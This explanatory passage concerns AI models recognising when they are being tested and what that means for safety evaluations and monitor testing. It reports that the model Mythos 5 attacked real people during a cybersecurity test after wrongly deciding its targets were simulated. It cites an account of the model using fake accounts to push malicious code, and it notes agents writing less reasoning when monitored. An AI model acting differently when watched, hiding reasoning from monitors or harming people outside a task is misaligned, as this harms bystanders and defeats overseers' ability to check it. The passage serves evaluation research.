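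AISI's 96 per cent also needs to be compared with how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use, a figure that is much harder to get. If that figure is also 96 per cent, the model's suspicion can't separate tests from real use, and the model should behave about the same in both. The test results are in more doubt if the model rarely suspects a test during ordinary use.

AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

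The incident behind that comparison involved the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. "It was only a test" is therefore a poor excuse for bad behaviour in a test, and the researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

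OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. A company that measures a monitor's recall on agents that don't know about it may therefore overestimate its recall on agents that do.

A developer can avoid the problem by planting misbehaviour in finished transcripts, changing an action here and there. No model is running that could notice the test, so the results measure only the monitor. But people can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have already thought of. To discover new kinds, the developer has to let a model act freely in a realistic setting, where it may suspect that it is being tested. Even then the range is narrow, and AISI acknowledges that it tests only a limited number of scenarios.
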